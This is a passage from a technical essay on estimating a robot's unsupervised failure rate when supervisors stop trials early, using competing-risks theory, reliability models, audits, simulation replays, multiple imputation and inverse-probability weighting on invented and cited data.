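| 15 | 20 timeouts, unrelated to how the placements were going | 20 |
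| 25 | 10 successes | 10 |

Half of the placements that reached second 25 succeeded then. Without timeouts, 40 placements would have reached it and about 20 of them would have succeeded, so the cumulative incidence of success is 40% + 20% = 60%. The Aalen–Johansen estimate is also 60%. If stops are assigned an infinite time, the risk set at second 25 has 40 placements, including 20 that were stopped long before. Only 10 of the 40 succeeded at that point, so the curve gives $1 - 0.6 \times 0.75$, or 55%.

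The remedy is to remove stopped placements from the risk set at the rate at which timeouts would have removed them. Fine and Gray's method does this by reducing their weight. Half of the running placements timed out at second 15, so from then on each of the 20 stopped placements counts as half. The risk set at second 25 becomes 30, and the estimate becomes $1 - 0.6 \times 2/3$, or 60%. In a benchmark with a fixed time limit, the evaluator knows when each stopped placement would have timed out and can instead censor it at that moment, which is simpler.

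Without this correction, the curves understate the success of programs that supervisors stop often. In PhAIL, the error is probably small for the three programs whose runs rarely ended in a safety stop. It may be larger for SmolVLA, which had far more safety stops, though SmolVLA would still rank last.

### Why the data cannot show how stops and failures are related

An evaluator can estimate the cumulative incidence without asking what would have happened in the stopped trials, but must ask this to estimate the unassisted failure rate. It was impossible to tell from the invented data whether the stops were independent of coming failures, and a theorem shows that the same is true of every data set of this kind, however large.

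Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, imagines an animal exposed to several causes of death. Each cause has a potential survival time, the age at which the animal would die if that were the only risk. The experimenter sees only the earliest of these times and its cause. Tsiatis proved that for any observed pattern of ages and causes, some set of independent potential survival times would produce the same pattern. David Cox had noted this for two causes in 1959.

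For robots, this means that any log of failures and stops could have come from some robot whose supervisor stops trials regardless of whether a failure is coming. A good fit from a model that assumes independence is therefore no evidence that the stops were independent of failures. Tsiatis criticised studies that assumed independence and found it reassuring that their calculated figures agreed with the observed ones.

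He also gave an example of how wrong the assumption can be. Two risks have the joint survival function

$$P(Y_1 > t_1,\ Y_2 > t_2) = \exp(-0.1\,t_1 - 0.2\,t_2 - \delta\, t_1 t_2),$$

where $\delta$ sets how strongly the two times depend on each other. If the first risk were the only one, 61% of the animals would survive to age 5, whatever the value of $\delta$. An analyst who assumes independence would calculate 47% if $\delta$ is 0.02 and 17% if $\delta$ is 0.1, even with unlimited data. In this example, animals that resist one risk are more vulnerable to the other, so the calculation makes the first risk look too deadly. Censoring a competent supervisor's stops usually causes the opposite error.

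The 200 invented trials show the same thing without calculus. For each of the 25 stopped trials, the evaluator can fill in a failure time between the stop and second 60, or "no failure", without changing the 4 failures and 25 stops in the log or their times. The data therefore fit any number of prevented failures from 0 to 25, which is the same as the completion range. Assuming independence amounts to choosing a number close to 0.

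Lindqvist gives a version for constant rates, adapted from work by Tim Bedford and Isaac Meilijson. If failures occur at an observed rate $\lambda_1$ and stops at an observed rate $\lambda_2$, and the underlying failure rate is also constant, then that underlying rate is at least $\lambda_1$ and less than $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$. Assuming that stops are independent of failures gives $\lambda_1$, the most optimistic value. For the invented robot, the limits are the hourly rates calculated earlier, 1.3 for failures only and 9.4 for failures and stops together.

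### Bounds at every second

Arthur Peterson published bounds in 1976 that extend the completion range to every moment of the trial. If $F_1(t)$ and $F_2(t)$ are the cumulative incidences of failure and of stops, and $U(t)$ is the probability that an unsupervised robot would have failed by time $t$, then

$$F_1(t) \le U(t) \le F_1(t) + F_2(t).$$

The lower bound assumes that no stopped trial would have failed by time $t$, and the upper bound assumes that every stopped trial would have failed immediately after its stop.

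| By second | Lowest unassisted failure rate | Highest unassisted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| 35 | 1.5% | 9.0% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| 60 | 2.0% | 14.5% |

The bounds are equal until the first stop, and each stop widens the gap between them. Reporting them over time can be useful if the robot's real task is shorter than the test. For a 30-second task, the range is 1.0% to 8.5%, and the 10 stops at second 40 do not affect it.

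Not every curve that stays between the bounds is possible. Lindqvist reports a further condition, found by Martin Crowder, that the gap between $U(t)$ and $F_1(t)$ can never shrink over time. That gap is the share of trials that were stopped and would have failed by time $t$, and a trial that would have failed by second 20 would also have failed by second 60. For example, an unassisted failure rate of 8.5% at both second 20 and second 60 is within the bounds but impossible. It would require 15 prevented failures by second 20 but only 13 by second 60, because two more failures were observed in between.

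Narrowing the bounds requires an assumption from outside the log. If the analyst knows the copula, a function that describes how two times depend on each other separately from their individual distributions, they can calculate the unassisted failure curve. Assuming independence means choosing one particular copula. Recorded circumstances can also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which the result of Cox and Tsiatis no longer holds once regression variables are included, for two common families of models. An evaluator who recorded the weight of each cup might try this, but would have to assume that weight affects failures and stops in the way the model specifies.

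Lindqvist cites a 1978 paper by Ross Prentice and colleagues, who rejected potential failure times because they depend on untestable assumptions, and recommended analysing only the observable hazards. Lindqvist replies that using prior knowledge of how the events come about often makes sense in practice. Lindqvist's position is more useful for robots, because the observable hazards describe only what happens with a supervisor.

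### Maintenance crews who act on warning signs

Reliability engineers have studied a very similar problem for decades. A maintenance crew may repair a rattling pump before it breaks. The repair hides when the pump would have failed, just as a supervisor's stop hides how the trial would have ended. Lindqvist notes that analysts often assume the repair and failure times are independent, which implies that critical failures would be no more frequent if all preventive maintenance ended. He calls this completely unreasonable.

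In 1993, Roger Cooke proposed a different assumption, called random signs censoring. Let $X$ be the time at which the component would fail and $Z$ the time at which the crew would repair it. Under random signs, whether the repair comes first ($Z < X$) is independent of $X$. *Modelling of Dependent Competing Risks by First Passage Times of Wiener Processes* (Lindqvist and Skogsrud, 2006) describes a component that gives some signal before it fails, which the crew detects with a probability that does not depend on the component's age. The failure times of components that fail in service then have the same distribution as the failure times all components would have without repair.

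The resulting estimate can be far from the one that independence gives. Suppose ten robot runs end in failure after 50 minutes on average, and a supervisor stops twenty others after 40 minutes on average. Under independence with a constant failure rate, the estimated mean time to failure is the total running time divided by the number of failures, or 1,300/10 = 130 minutes. Under random signs, it is the average length of the ten failed runs, 50 minutes.

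Each assumption has a typical way of going wrong. A supervisor who sometimes presses the button for no reason interrupts long runs more often than short ones, because long runs leave more time for it. The failed runs are then mostly short, so 50 minutes is too pessimistic. A supervisor who gets tired catches fewer failures late in a run, which makes the average length of the failed runs too high.

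Cooke also showed that some random signs model fits the data if and only if, at every time $t$, the share of all observed repairs that have happened by then exceeds the share of all observed failures that have happened by then. Otherwise, the random signs assumption is false. Meeting this condition doesn't prove that the crew behaved that way.

Records on aircraft radios show how little a good fit proves. An airline removed 325 radios that seemed to have failed, and its workshop confirmed the failure in 218 but found that the other 107 worked. The airline removed another 44 because they had reached its 630-hour limit. Lindqvist and Skogsrud find that the records meet Cooke's condition after about 100 hours, but it is less clear whether they do before then. However, Lindqvist, Langseth and Støve (2003), in *Modeling of Dependence Between Critical Failure and Preventive Maintenance*, also tested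 a model in which the two kinds of removal are independent and have constant rates, and could not reject it (p ≈ 0.15). Nobody knows whether the 107 working radios were about to fail or were false alarms, and the same doubt applies to every early stop.

### Adding how late the crew reacts

The random signs assumption makes the failure times estimable but specifies little about when the crew acts. The repair alert model keeps this assumption and adds an increasing function $G$, which describes how the crew's alertness builds up over time. For a component that would have failed at time $x$ and that the crew repairs first, the probability that the repair comes by time $z$ is $G(z)/G(x)$. Lindqvist and Langseth (2004) show in *Statistical Modelling and Inference for Component Failure Times Under Preventive Maintenance* that the data then determine the failure distribution, the share of failures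 that the crew prevents, and $G$ up to a constant factor.

A simple choice is $G(t) = t^\beta$, for which the average repair comes $\beta/(\beta+1)$ of the way to the failure it prevents. In the example with long runs, the average stop at 40 minutes is 80% of the average failure time of 50 minutes, so $\beta$ is 4. For the radios, Lindqvist and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at about 9, which puts the average removal 90% of the way to failure, but the 95% interval runs from 3 to infinity. That analysis left out the 44 radios removed at 630 hours, and a graph that includes them suggests a $\beta$ of about 5. For an industrial component in the OREDA reliability database, Lindqvist and Langseth estimated $\beta$ at about 0.7, so the repair crew acted, on average, about 40% of the way to failure.

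With robots, $\beta$ would measure how long a supervisor waits before pressing the button. But $\beta$ would not help to check the model, because for any data that random signs fits, there is essentially one repair alert model that also fits.

Lindqvist and Skogsrud model the warning that comes before a failure. A component's wear drifts upwards with random fluctuations, and the component gives a signal when the wear reaches one level and fails when it reaches a higher one. For the radios, they estimated that the signal comes at 84% of the failure level and that the airline notices it 32% of the time. In a variant, the level at which somebody reacts varies randomly between cases, as it would with a mixture of timid and bold supervisors. The random signs assumption still holds as long as that level is independent of how the wear develops.

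### Random signs applied to robot trials

Unlike radios, which all fail eventually, most robot trials would never fail. Once the robot has cleared the table it can no longer fail, so the failure time $X$ of a good trial is infinite. Random signs requires the chance of a stop before failure to be the same for every value of $X$, including infinity. That chance is the catch rate $s$ for trials that would fail and the needless-stop rate $f$ for trials that would not, so random signs requires $s = f$. Dropping the stops is harmless under the same condition and gives the same estimate, 4 in 175 or 2.3%.

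In the invented data $s$ is 80% and $f$ is 5%, so the assumption is badly wrong. Checking Cooke's condition would have revealed this, because 2 of the 4 observed failures had happened by second 15, but none of the 25 stops had. With so few failures, though, that difference could easily be chance. A weaker assumption is that the supervisor catches the same share of early and late failures, which would at least make the timing of the observed failures representative. This is also wrong here, since the supervisor caught neither of the 2 failures at second 15 but caught 16 of the 18 that would have come later.

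Random signs suits tasks that continue until something breaks, such as a robot that sorts parcels all day. In such tasks $X$ is finite, and a 60-second trial covers only part of a longer run. A supervisor can stop a trial that would have failed at second 90. That stop counts as needless within the 60 seconds, so $s$ can exceed $f$ without violating the assumption. But the time limit cuts off most of the failures and stops that the method needs. Only 44 of the 369 radios reached the limit of 630 hours, compared with 171 of the 200 invented trials. The evaluator would have to assume a shape for the failure curve and extend it far beyond second 60 from 29 events.

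The alert-delay model, which Dijoux and Gaudoin published in *The alert-delay competing risks model for maintenance analysis* (2009), allows for the time a crew needs to react. It sets

$$Z = pX + \varepsilon,$$

so the warning comes after a fixed share $p$ of the component's life, and the repair follows after a random delay $\varepsilon$ that is independent of $X$. If the delay is longer than the life that remains, the component fails first. A slowly developing failure leaves more time to react, so the crew is more likely to prevent it, which random signs does not allow. If the analyst also assumes particular distributions for $X$ and $\varepsilon$, the data can yield estimates of both and of $p$. Dijoux and Gaudoin report that the model fits some data sets that the repair alert model could not.

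The model matches the earlier description of Robot 3, whose gripper drifts for several seconds before anything falls. But if a trial would never fail, $X$ is infinite, and when $p$ is above zero the warning never comes, so the supervisor never stops that trial. Every stopped trial would therefore have failed, so $f = 0$ and the estimate for the invented data is 14.5%. Two models of supervisors who act on warning signs give 2.3% and 14.5% from the same log.

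Statistical tests can help choose between models of this kind, but few exist. *Testing an “Exponential Delay Time model” against a “Random Sign Censoring model”* (Dauxois, Jomhoori and Yousefzadeh, 2014) presents one that compares random signs with a model in which a component first develops a defect and fails some time later. Such a test can reject a particular model, but by Tsiatis's theorem a model with independent risks will always fit the same data equally well.

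## Estimating what the stopped trials would have done

Since the log of failures and stops fits any number of prevented failures, the evaluator needs evidence from outside it. The missing quantity is still $q$, the share of stops that prevented a failure. For the first invented robot, the formula for the failure rate without a supervisor becomes

$$\frac{4 + 25q}{200},$$

so each prevented failure adds half a percentage point. With the true $q$ of 0.64, the formula gives 10%.

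### What a claim requires of the supervisor

Suppose the maker claims that the robot would fail in at most 5% of trials without a supervisor. That allows 10 failures in 200 trials, and the evaluator has already seen 4. The claim therefore holds for these trials only if at most 6 of the 25 stops prevented a failure, which means $q \le 0.24$ and at least 19 needless stops. Someone who knows the supervisor can probably say whether that is believable, even if they could not estimate $q$ itself.

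This is a tipping-point analysis, which finds how far the missing outcomes would have to depart from an assumption before the conclusion changes. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2026) sets a bound on the effect to zero and solves for the amount of informative missingness. In its running example, the solution for one parameter is about 1.00, its largest possible value, so missing data of that kind could not reverse the conclusion. A claim that the invented robot fails in at most 15% of trials also holds, because even $q = 1$ gives a failure rate of only 14.5%.

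The 5% claim is much weaker if the maker applies it to future trials with 95% confidence. Wilson's one-sided upper limit is 4.4% for 4 failures in 200 trials and 5.05% for 5, so the claim would no longer hold if even one of the 25 stops prevented a failure.

Comparing two robots involves two unknowns, the shares $q_2$ and $q_3$ of each robot's stops that prevented a failure. Robot 2 had 18 failures and 56 stops, and Robot 3 had 4 failures and 40 stops. Robot 3 is worse whenever $4 + 40q_3 > 18 + 56q_2$, which simplifies to $q_3 > 0.35 + 1.4q_2$. If a tenth of Robot 2's stops prevented a failure, Robot 3 is worse if more than about half of its own did, although it did better under every counting rule. Drug trials also use this two-way form. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reports that the analysts of the evoke trials planned to add penalties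 to the values they had filled in for missing patients, and to look for the combinations that would change the main result.

### Judging the videos

The easiest way to estimate $q$ is to have people watch the video of each stopped trial and predict how it would have ended. They will probably predict too many failures because they know that someone stopped the trial. The annotators who marked danger in the off-road driving videos had the same problem.

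The evaluator can measure this bias by mixing in control clips, which come from completed trials and are cut off at a similar moment, without telling the judges which clips are which. Suppose the judges predict failure for 20 of the 25 stopped trials, which would put the robot's failure rate at 12%. On the control clips, they predict failure for 95% of the trials that failed and 50% of those that succeeded. If they make errors at the same rates on the stopped trials, then $0.80 = 0.95q + 0.50(1 - q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of stopped trials that would have failed. Solving gives $q = 0.67$ and a failure rate of 10.3%.

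The correction assumes that the errors are the same for stopped and untouched trials, which is doubtful because the trials that alarmed a supervisor probably look worse. It also needs many clips of real failures. The invented data contain only 4, so the evaluator would have to take more from earlier tests.

Supervisors may also step in because a robot has stalled. A stalled robot may recover, so a judge who treats every stall as a coming failure will overestimate $q$. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of steering robots supervised a simulated one on three tasks while it learned from their corrections. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. By the paper's reference measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. They were teaching the robot, so they may have stepped in more readily than a safety supervisor would.

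### Simulating from the logged state

If the log contains the robot's full state at the moment of the stop, a simulator can continue the trial. The evaluator loads the positions of the arm and objects, runs the same version of the control program to second 60, and records how the simulated trial ends.

The best-known early use of this method was in self-driving cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, nearly all of them in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. After each takeover, the company simulated what the car would have done with the software it was running at the time. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, a model of human reactions replaced that path, since a real driver would have braked or swerved. The cars had 20 real contacts,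 and 27 takeovers led to contact in simulation. Two of the real contacts would have been worse without the takeover, so the paper lists 18 actual and 29 simulated events. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which puts $q$ for collisions below 0.1%, though the count includes routine takeovers that had nothing to do with safety. The human model gave only one response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary. Waymo described such simulations as informative but not definitive.

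Predicting the outcome is harder for a robot arm than for a car, because it often depends on friction and on exactly how the fingers touch an object. Some researchers now use learned world models, which predict video of what happens next. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested one on six robot control programs, using the same 90 sessions for each. The model generated the video of each session from its first camera image and the program's commands, and GPT-5 then judged whether the task had succeeded. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 across the six programs.

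That result is encouraging for ranking programs, but it is weaker evidence that the model can predict how stopped trials would have ended. The correlation would be the same if every predicted rate were ten percentage points too high, and errors on single sessions can cancel out in an average. The model also received the commands the program had issued, and a stopped trial has none after the stop. The program would have to issue new commands in response to images the model generated, so errors could build up.

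### Replaying the same moment many times

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) avoided the gap between simulation and reality by working entirely in simulation. They ran two learned control programs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on tabletop tasks in 1,562 episodes, of which 262 failed. Every 8 or 10 steps they saved the complete state of the simulator and the program. They then ran 128,340 continuations from these saved states. In some, the program simply carried on. In others, it carried on after a short scripted recovery in which the arm froze, released anything it seemed to be holding and pulled back.

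A saved state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from it was at least 50%. Of the 66 failed episodes in the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 contained a state that was recoverable if the program carried on, compared with 34 when the scripted recovery was also available. But on a version of the program weakened with random disturbances, the script lowered the number of failures with a recoverable state, from 50 of 51 when the program carried on to 43 with the script.

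The 14 failures affect how $q$ should be interpreted. Each continuation included small random disturbances to the arm's movements. Without these disturbances, continuing never succeeded in any of the 61 failures that the researchers could replay exactly. With them, some of the same episodes would probably have succeeded if continued from certain moments. It is therefore better to give each stopped trial a probability of failure than to assume it had a single unknown outcome, and $q$ is the average of those probabilities. A stopped trial that fails in 4 of 10 continuations counts as 0.4 of a failure.

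Replays need checking before anyone relies on them. In one check, all 3,000 restored episodes reproduced the recorded arm movements exactly, but a stricter test found that the robot's camera images did not match in tasks with sensor noise. The researchers corrected this and reran the affected episodes. The time limit for each continuation also matters. In an auxiliary test on π0.5, giving each continuation a fresh time limit instead of the time left in the original episode changed the classification of 29 of 55 failures. For the invented robot, a trial stopped at second 40 should get only the remaining 20 seconds.

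Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested automatic alarms on episodes that had already finished, so the true outcomes were known. One alarm went off when the arm stopped making progress. On OpenVLA-OFT, which failed in 13.7% of episodes, it flagged 87.9% of the failures and 7.25% of the successes. If the alarm had stopped those episodes, the measured failure rate would have been 1.7% counting them as successes and 20.0% counting them as failures, and $q$, the share of stopped episodes that would have failed, would have been 66%. On π0.5, the same alarm flagged 51.9% of failures and 7.04% of successes, so $q$ would have been only 49%. An estimate of $q$ from one policy can therefore be wrong for another, even with the same alarm.

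They also found that if each alarm leads to a stop and a reset, even a detector that flagged every failure immediately could stop only 2.0% to 3.3% of the good episodes before the resets took more time than the early stops saved. The limit is so low because every failure in these tests was a robot running out of time, so stopping early saved only some running time. A supervisor protecting someone's hand should accept far more needless stops, which will make $q$ lower.

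Some failed episodes included a dropped object, but the simulation did not model damage, so an evaluator can learn little from the study about how much harm a failure would do. Evaluators also cannot restore a physical robot to an earlier moment.

### Letting a random sample run on

An evaluator with a physical robot can instead rebuild some of the stopped situations with stand-in objects, such as a mannequin's hand and foam cups, and let the robot continue. If the evaluator picks 10 of the 25 stops at random and 6 of the rebuilt trials fail, then $q$ is about 0.6 and the estimated failure rate is (4 + 0.6 × 25)/200, or 9.5%.

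Ten checks leave a lot of uncertainty. Wilson's 95% interval for 6 in 10 runs from 31% to 83%. The outcomes of the checked trials are known, so the evaluator applies this interval only to the other 15:

$$\frac{4 + 6 + 15 \times 0.31}{200} \approx 7.3\%, \qquad \frac{4 + 6 + 15 \times 0.83}{200} \approx 11.2\%.$$

This range covers only the uncertainty in $q$. Even if $q$ were known, the number of failures among those 15 trials could vary by chance, and an exact calculation that allows for this gives 6.5% to 12.0%. Neither range covers the variation between sets of 200 trials.

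Each checked trial has to represent two and a half stopped ones. It would be a mistake to add only the 6 failures to the log and leave the 15 unchecked stops as successes. That gives 10 failures in 200 trials, or exactly 5%, and the maker's claim would pass.

An HIV treatment programme in Kenya shows how much this can matter. Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues (2008), in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts*, studied 8,977 patients, of whom 3,624 had missed visits. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of those and found out whether 621 of them were alive or dead. The estimated share of patients who died within a year of enrolling was 1.7% counting only the deaths the clinics already knew about, and 2.8% after adding those the workers discovered. When the researchers weighted the traced patients to represent all the dropouts, the estimate rose to 9.2%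 or 9.9%, depending on the method. The weighting follows double sampling, a method developed by the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin, who showed that simply pooling the traced patients with the rest can still seriously underestimate deaths.

In Kenya the workers gave priority to patients who had recently started treatment, and they failed to find nearly half of those they looked for. *Double Sampling for Informatively Missing Data* (2024) counts a patient as sampled only if the investigators selected the patient and obtained the outcome. In a robot audit, an evaluator might similarly select 13 stops but be unable to rebuild 3 of them. Those 3 may well be the fastest and most dangerous, in which case an estimate of $q$ from the other 10 would be too low.

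Stand-ins can also change the result. A mannequin does not pull its hand away, so the audit may count collisions that a person would have avoided. A foam cup weighs less than a china one, so the audit may miss drops. The evaluator can test this by running some ordinary trials with stand-ins and comparing their outcomes with those of ordinary trials without them.

A small audit can sometimes settle a claim. If none of the 10 checked trials had failed, an exact calculation would limit the prevented failures to 5 of the 25 with 95% confidence. The failure rate in the 200 trials would then be at most 4.5%, and the 5% claim would still hold. If one had failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 6%.

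### Running each scene with and without the supervisor

The evaluator can also run the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the supervisor and once without. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Body and Soul*, using 200 simulated kitchen scenes and an AI model as the supervisor. In their RoboHarness-Zero system, a learned control program called Xiaomi-Robotics-1 moves the robot while GPT-6 Astra watches the camera images. If the robot stalls or goes for the wrong object, Astra first rewords the instruction. After two failed attempts at the same step, Astra may briefly take over the arm.

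The robot succeeded in 115 scenes (57.5%) alone and in 141 (70.5%) with Astra. With Astra, it succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes it had failed alone, but failed in 11 of the 115 it had solved alone. Shen and colleagues applied McNemar's test, which uses only the scenes where the two runs had different outcomes. If supervision made no difference, a success with Astra and a success alone would be equally likely in each of these scenes, and a split as uneven as 37 to 11 would be very unlikely (p = 0.00022).

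Astra had intervened in all 11 lost scenes. In three of them, its corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. But the researchers also ran every scene a third time with no AI supervisor, repeating the original instruction every 160 steps, and the robot failed all 11 scenes then too. They conclude that a loss in one pair of runs is not enough to show that the intervention caused it.

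The third run differed from the first in 36 of the 200 scenes, with 19 successes turning into failures and 17 failures into successes. An evaluator with only one unsupervised run should therefore expect some of the apparent rescues and losses to be due to chance. Running each scene several times would show how many of them are.

We can also calculate $q$ from the published counts. Astra intervened in 96 scenes, and the robot failed 73 of those when it ran alone, so $q$ is 76%. If each intervention had ended the trial, as an emergency stop does, the evaluator would have seen 2 failures, 96 stops and 102 successes. Dropping the stops would have given a failure rate of 1.9%, whereas the robot failed 42.5% of scenes when it ran alone.

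| Control program | Supervisor | Failure rate alone | Completion range | Share of stopped trials that failed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Stall alarm | 13.7% | 1.7% to 20.0% | 66% |
| π0.5 | Stall alarm | 11.4% | 5.5% to 17.7% | 49% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.5% | 1.0% to 49.0% | 76% |

Putting 76% into the formula gives (2 + 73)/200, or 37.5%, which is five points below the robot's failure rate when it ran alone. The gap comes from 10 scenes that the robot failed alone but completed without any intervention while Astra was supervising. It also completed 9 of those 10 in the third run, so Astra's judgement probably had little to do with the gap.

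Nobody can reproduce a scene exactly on a physical robot, and the unsupervised run in each pair is the one the supervisor was there to prevent. If stand-ins make these runs safe, the evaluator may not need $q$, because the failure rate in a random set of unsupervised trials estimates the unassisted rate directly. An audit needs fewer unsupervised trials, since it repeats only the situations that worried the supervisor.

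### Filling in the missing endings more than once

After the audit of 10 stops, 15 trials still have no outcome. The evaluator could fill these in, for example by marking 9 of the 15 as failures to match the 60% failure rate in the audit, and then analyse the 200 trials as if they were complete. The estimate of 9.5% would be right on average, but its standard error would be too small because the calculation would count guesses as observations. *Missing data in ecology* (2025) notes that filling in a data set only once causes this problem whichever method produces the values.

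Rubin proposed multiple imputation as the remedy. In the invented example it works as follows.

1. Draw a value of $q$ at random from a distribution centred on 60% and as wide as ten checked stops justify.
2. Mark each of the 15 unchecked trials as a failure with that probability.
3. Calculate the failure rate of the completed set of 200 trials, and its variance.
4. Repeat the whole process, say 50 times.

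The first step matters because 60% is only an estimate of $q$ from the audit. Using 60% every time would leave out the uncertainty in that estimate.

Rubin's rules then combine the $M$ results. If $\theta_i$ is the failure rate in completed set $i$ and $W_i$ is its variance, the estimate is the average $\bar\theta$ of the rates, and its variance is

$$\bar{W} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)B, \qquad B = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\theta_i - \bar\theta)^2.$$

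$\bar{W}$ is the average of the variances $W_i$ and reflects the limited number of trials. $B$ measures how much the rate changes from one set of guesses to the next. In the example, $\bar{W}$ is about 4.3 (in squared percentage points) and $B$ is about 2.0, so the total is about 6.4 and the standard error is 2.5 points. The approximate 95% interval is 4.6% to 14.4%. An analyst with only one filled-in set cannot calculate $B$ and would report a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval of about 5.4% to 13.6%.

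Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, repeat a rule of thumb that the number of completed datasets should be at least the percentage of cases with missing data. That means at least 8 here, though 20 to 100 are now common because extra datasets take little computing time.

Multiple imputation adds no information about $q$. Standard software usually assumes that data are missing at random, meaning that the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself once the recorded variables are taken into account. If an evaluator gave such software the 200 trials with 25 blank outcomes and no audit, it would fill in the blanks based on the 175 trials that nobody stopped. About 2.3% of the blanks would become failures, so the estimated failure rate would be about the same as if the evaluator had dropped the stopped trials. Austin and colleagues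 illustrate how the assumption can fail with wealthy people, who are less likely to report their income in surveys even after accounting for everything else known about them. Stops are similar if the supervisor reacts to something the log does not record.

Rubin's formula can also give a variance that is too large. *Comment on “Analysis of Longitudinal Trials With Protocol Deviations”* (2014) explains that this happens when the person filling in the values assumes more than the person analysing them. In its extreme example, every patient on a drug leaves the trial, and their outcomes are filled in from the comparison group. The drug's estimated benefit is then zero every time, but the formula still gives it a positive variance. Something similar would happen if an evaluator filled in one control program's stopped trials from another's record and then compared the two.

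### Weighting the trials that the supervisor left alone

The log may already contain some information about $q$ if the supervisor sometimes lets a worrying trial continue. Suppose the robot's force sensor detects a warning sign, a slight slip of the object, in 30 of the 200 trials. The supervisor stops 25 of these and lets the other 5 continue, and 3 of those 5 fail. Of the 170 trials with no warning sign, 1 fails.

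Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting uses the 5 warned trials that were left alone to represent all 30 warned trials. A warned trial had a 5 in 30 chance of being left alone, so each of the 5 gets a weight of 30/5 = 6. Three of them failed, as did one trial with no warning sign, so the estimated number of failures is 3 × 6 + 1 = 19, and the failure rate is 9.5%. The survival curve gave only 2.1% for the same data because it moved the stopped trials' weight onto other trials, most of which had no warning sign.

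This calculation assumes that the supervisor makes one decision per trial, when the sign appears. If the supervisor can stop a trial at any second, the evaluator estimates the chance that the supervisor lets the trial continue at each second and multiplies these chances together.

The method also assumes that nothing else affects which warned trials the supervisor stops. That is nearly true here, since 16 of the 25 stopped trials would have failed (64%), compared with 3 of the 5 left alone (60%). A more discerning supervisor would break the assumption, for example by leaving alone only the 5 mildest cases. If 1 of those failed and the other 3 observed failures came without warning, the estimate would be (6 + 3)/200, or 4.5%, although the true rate would still be 10%. The evaluator could reduce the problem by logging more of what the supervisor sees, such as how far the object slipped and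 how close the gripper was to a hand.

Even when the assumption holds, the estimate depends on only 5 trials. Wilson's 95% interval for 3 in 5 runs from 23% to 88%, which puts the robot's failure rate between about 4% and 14%. That is nearly as wide as the completion range. In Kubota and colleagues' formula for the loss of precision, a trial contributes $S/G - S^2$ to the variance, where $S$ is its chance of surviving and $G$ its chance of being left alone. For a warned trial, with $S = 0.4$ and $G = 1/6$, this is 2.24, compared with 0.24 if nobody stopped any trial.

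To recover some precision, Kubota and colleagues add a model that predicts every outcome, and they use the weighted trials only to correct its errors. Suppose a simulator predicts that each of the 30 warned trials has a 70% chance of failing, which makes 21 failures. It also predicts 3.5 failures among the 5 trials left alone, but only 3 of them failed. Multiplying the excess of 0.5 by the weight of 6 gives a correction of 3 failures, which lowers the total to 18, as before. If the simulator's predictions differ from trial to trial and are reasonably accurate, the corrections are small and the estimate varies less. Their proof that this estimator is unbiased still requires correct probabilities that each trial is left alone.

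If the supervisor stops every warned trial, the weight is 30 divided by 0, and the evaluator can't estimate anything from the log, however many trials they run. In tests with stand-in objects, the evaluator can avoid this by randomly choosing one in six warned trials for the supervisor to leave alone. The chance that a trial is left alone is then known in advance and doesn't depend on how dangerous the trial looks.

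## Late stops and the severity they hide

After a late stop, we know the robot failed, but not how severe the failure would have become. If a gripper is squeezing a hand with 40 newtons (N) when the operator stops it, the peak force without the stop would have been at least 40 N. The trial therefore counts as a failure, with its severity right-censored at 40 N.

Suppose another hypothetical robot touches a person in 10 of 200 trials, and the supervisor stops 4 of those contacts while the force is still rising. There are no other stops. An evaluator who logs the 4 as ordinary interventions has 6 known contacts and 4 unknown outcomes, so the completion range is 3% to 5%, even though the video shows all 10 contacts and the rate is 5%. An evaluator who counts all 10 but logs the force at the stop as the final force gets the rate right but underestimates the severity.

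### Ten contacts

The six uninterrupted contacts had peak forces of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 100 N. The supervisor stopped the other four at 30, 40, 50 and 60 N.

If the evaluator takes the stopped readings as final, the mean is 480/10, or 48 N. That is how hard the robot pressed on average with a supervisor present, provided the force did not climb further while the arm was braking. It underestimates how hard the robot would press on its own, because each of the four stopped contacts would have gone higher. Dropping those four gives 300/6, or 50 N, which is probably also too low, because harder contacts usually take longer to peak and so give the supervisor more time to stop them.

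A third option is to assume a shape for the distribution of peak forces and fit it to all ten readings. The simplest shape is the exponential, which has one parameter, the mean $\theta$. A contact that peaked at $x$ contributes its probability density, $\frac{1}{\theta}e^{-x/\theta}$. A contact stopped at $c$ contributes the probability of going beyond $c$, which is $e^{-c/\theta}$. Multiplying the ten terms gives

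$$L(\theta) = \theta^{-6}\, e^{-480/\theta},$$

which is largest at $\theta = 480/6 = 80$ N. The stopped contacts add their force to the numerator but nothing to the denominator. The mean time to failure under a constant hazard has the same formula, with running time in place of force. ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential MLE Solution with Right Censored Data* gives the standard error as the estimate divided by the square root of the number of failures, which is 80/√6 here, or about 33 N.

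The 80 N estimate depends heavily on the assumption that peak forces are exponentially distributed. Under that assumption, a contact that has reached any given force will rise by another 80 N on average. The four stopped contacts would therefore have expected peaks of 110, 120, 130 and 140 N, although only one of the six completed contacts went above 60 N. The model also predicts that 22% of contacts peak below 20 N, but none of the ten did.

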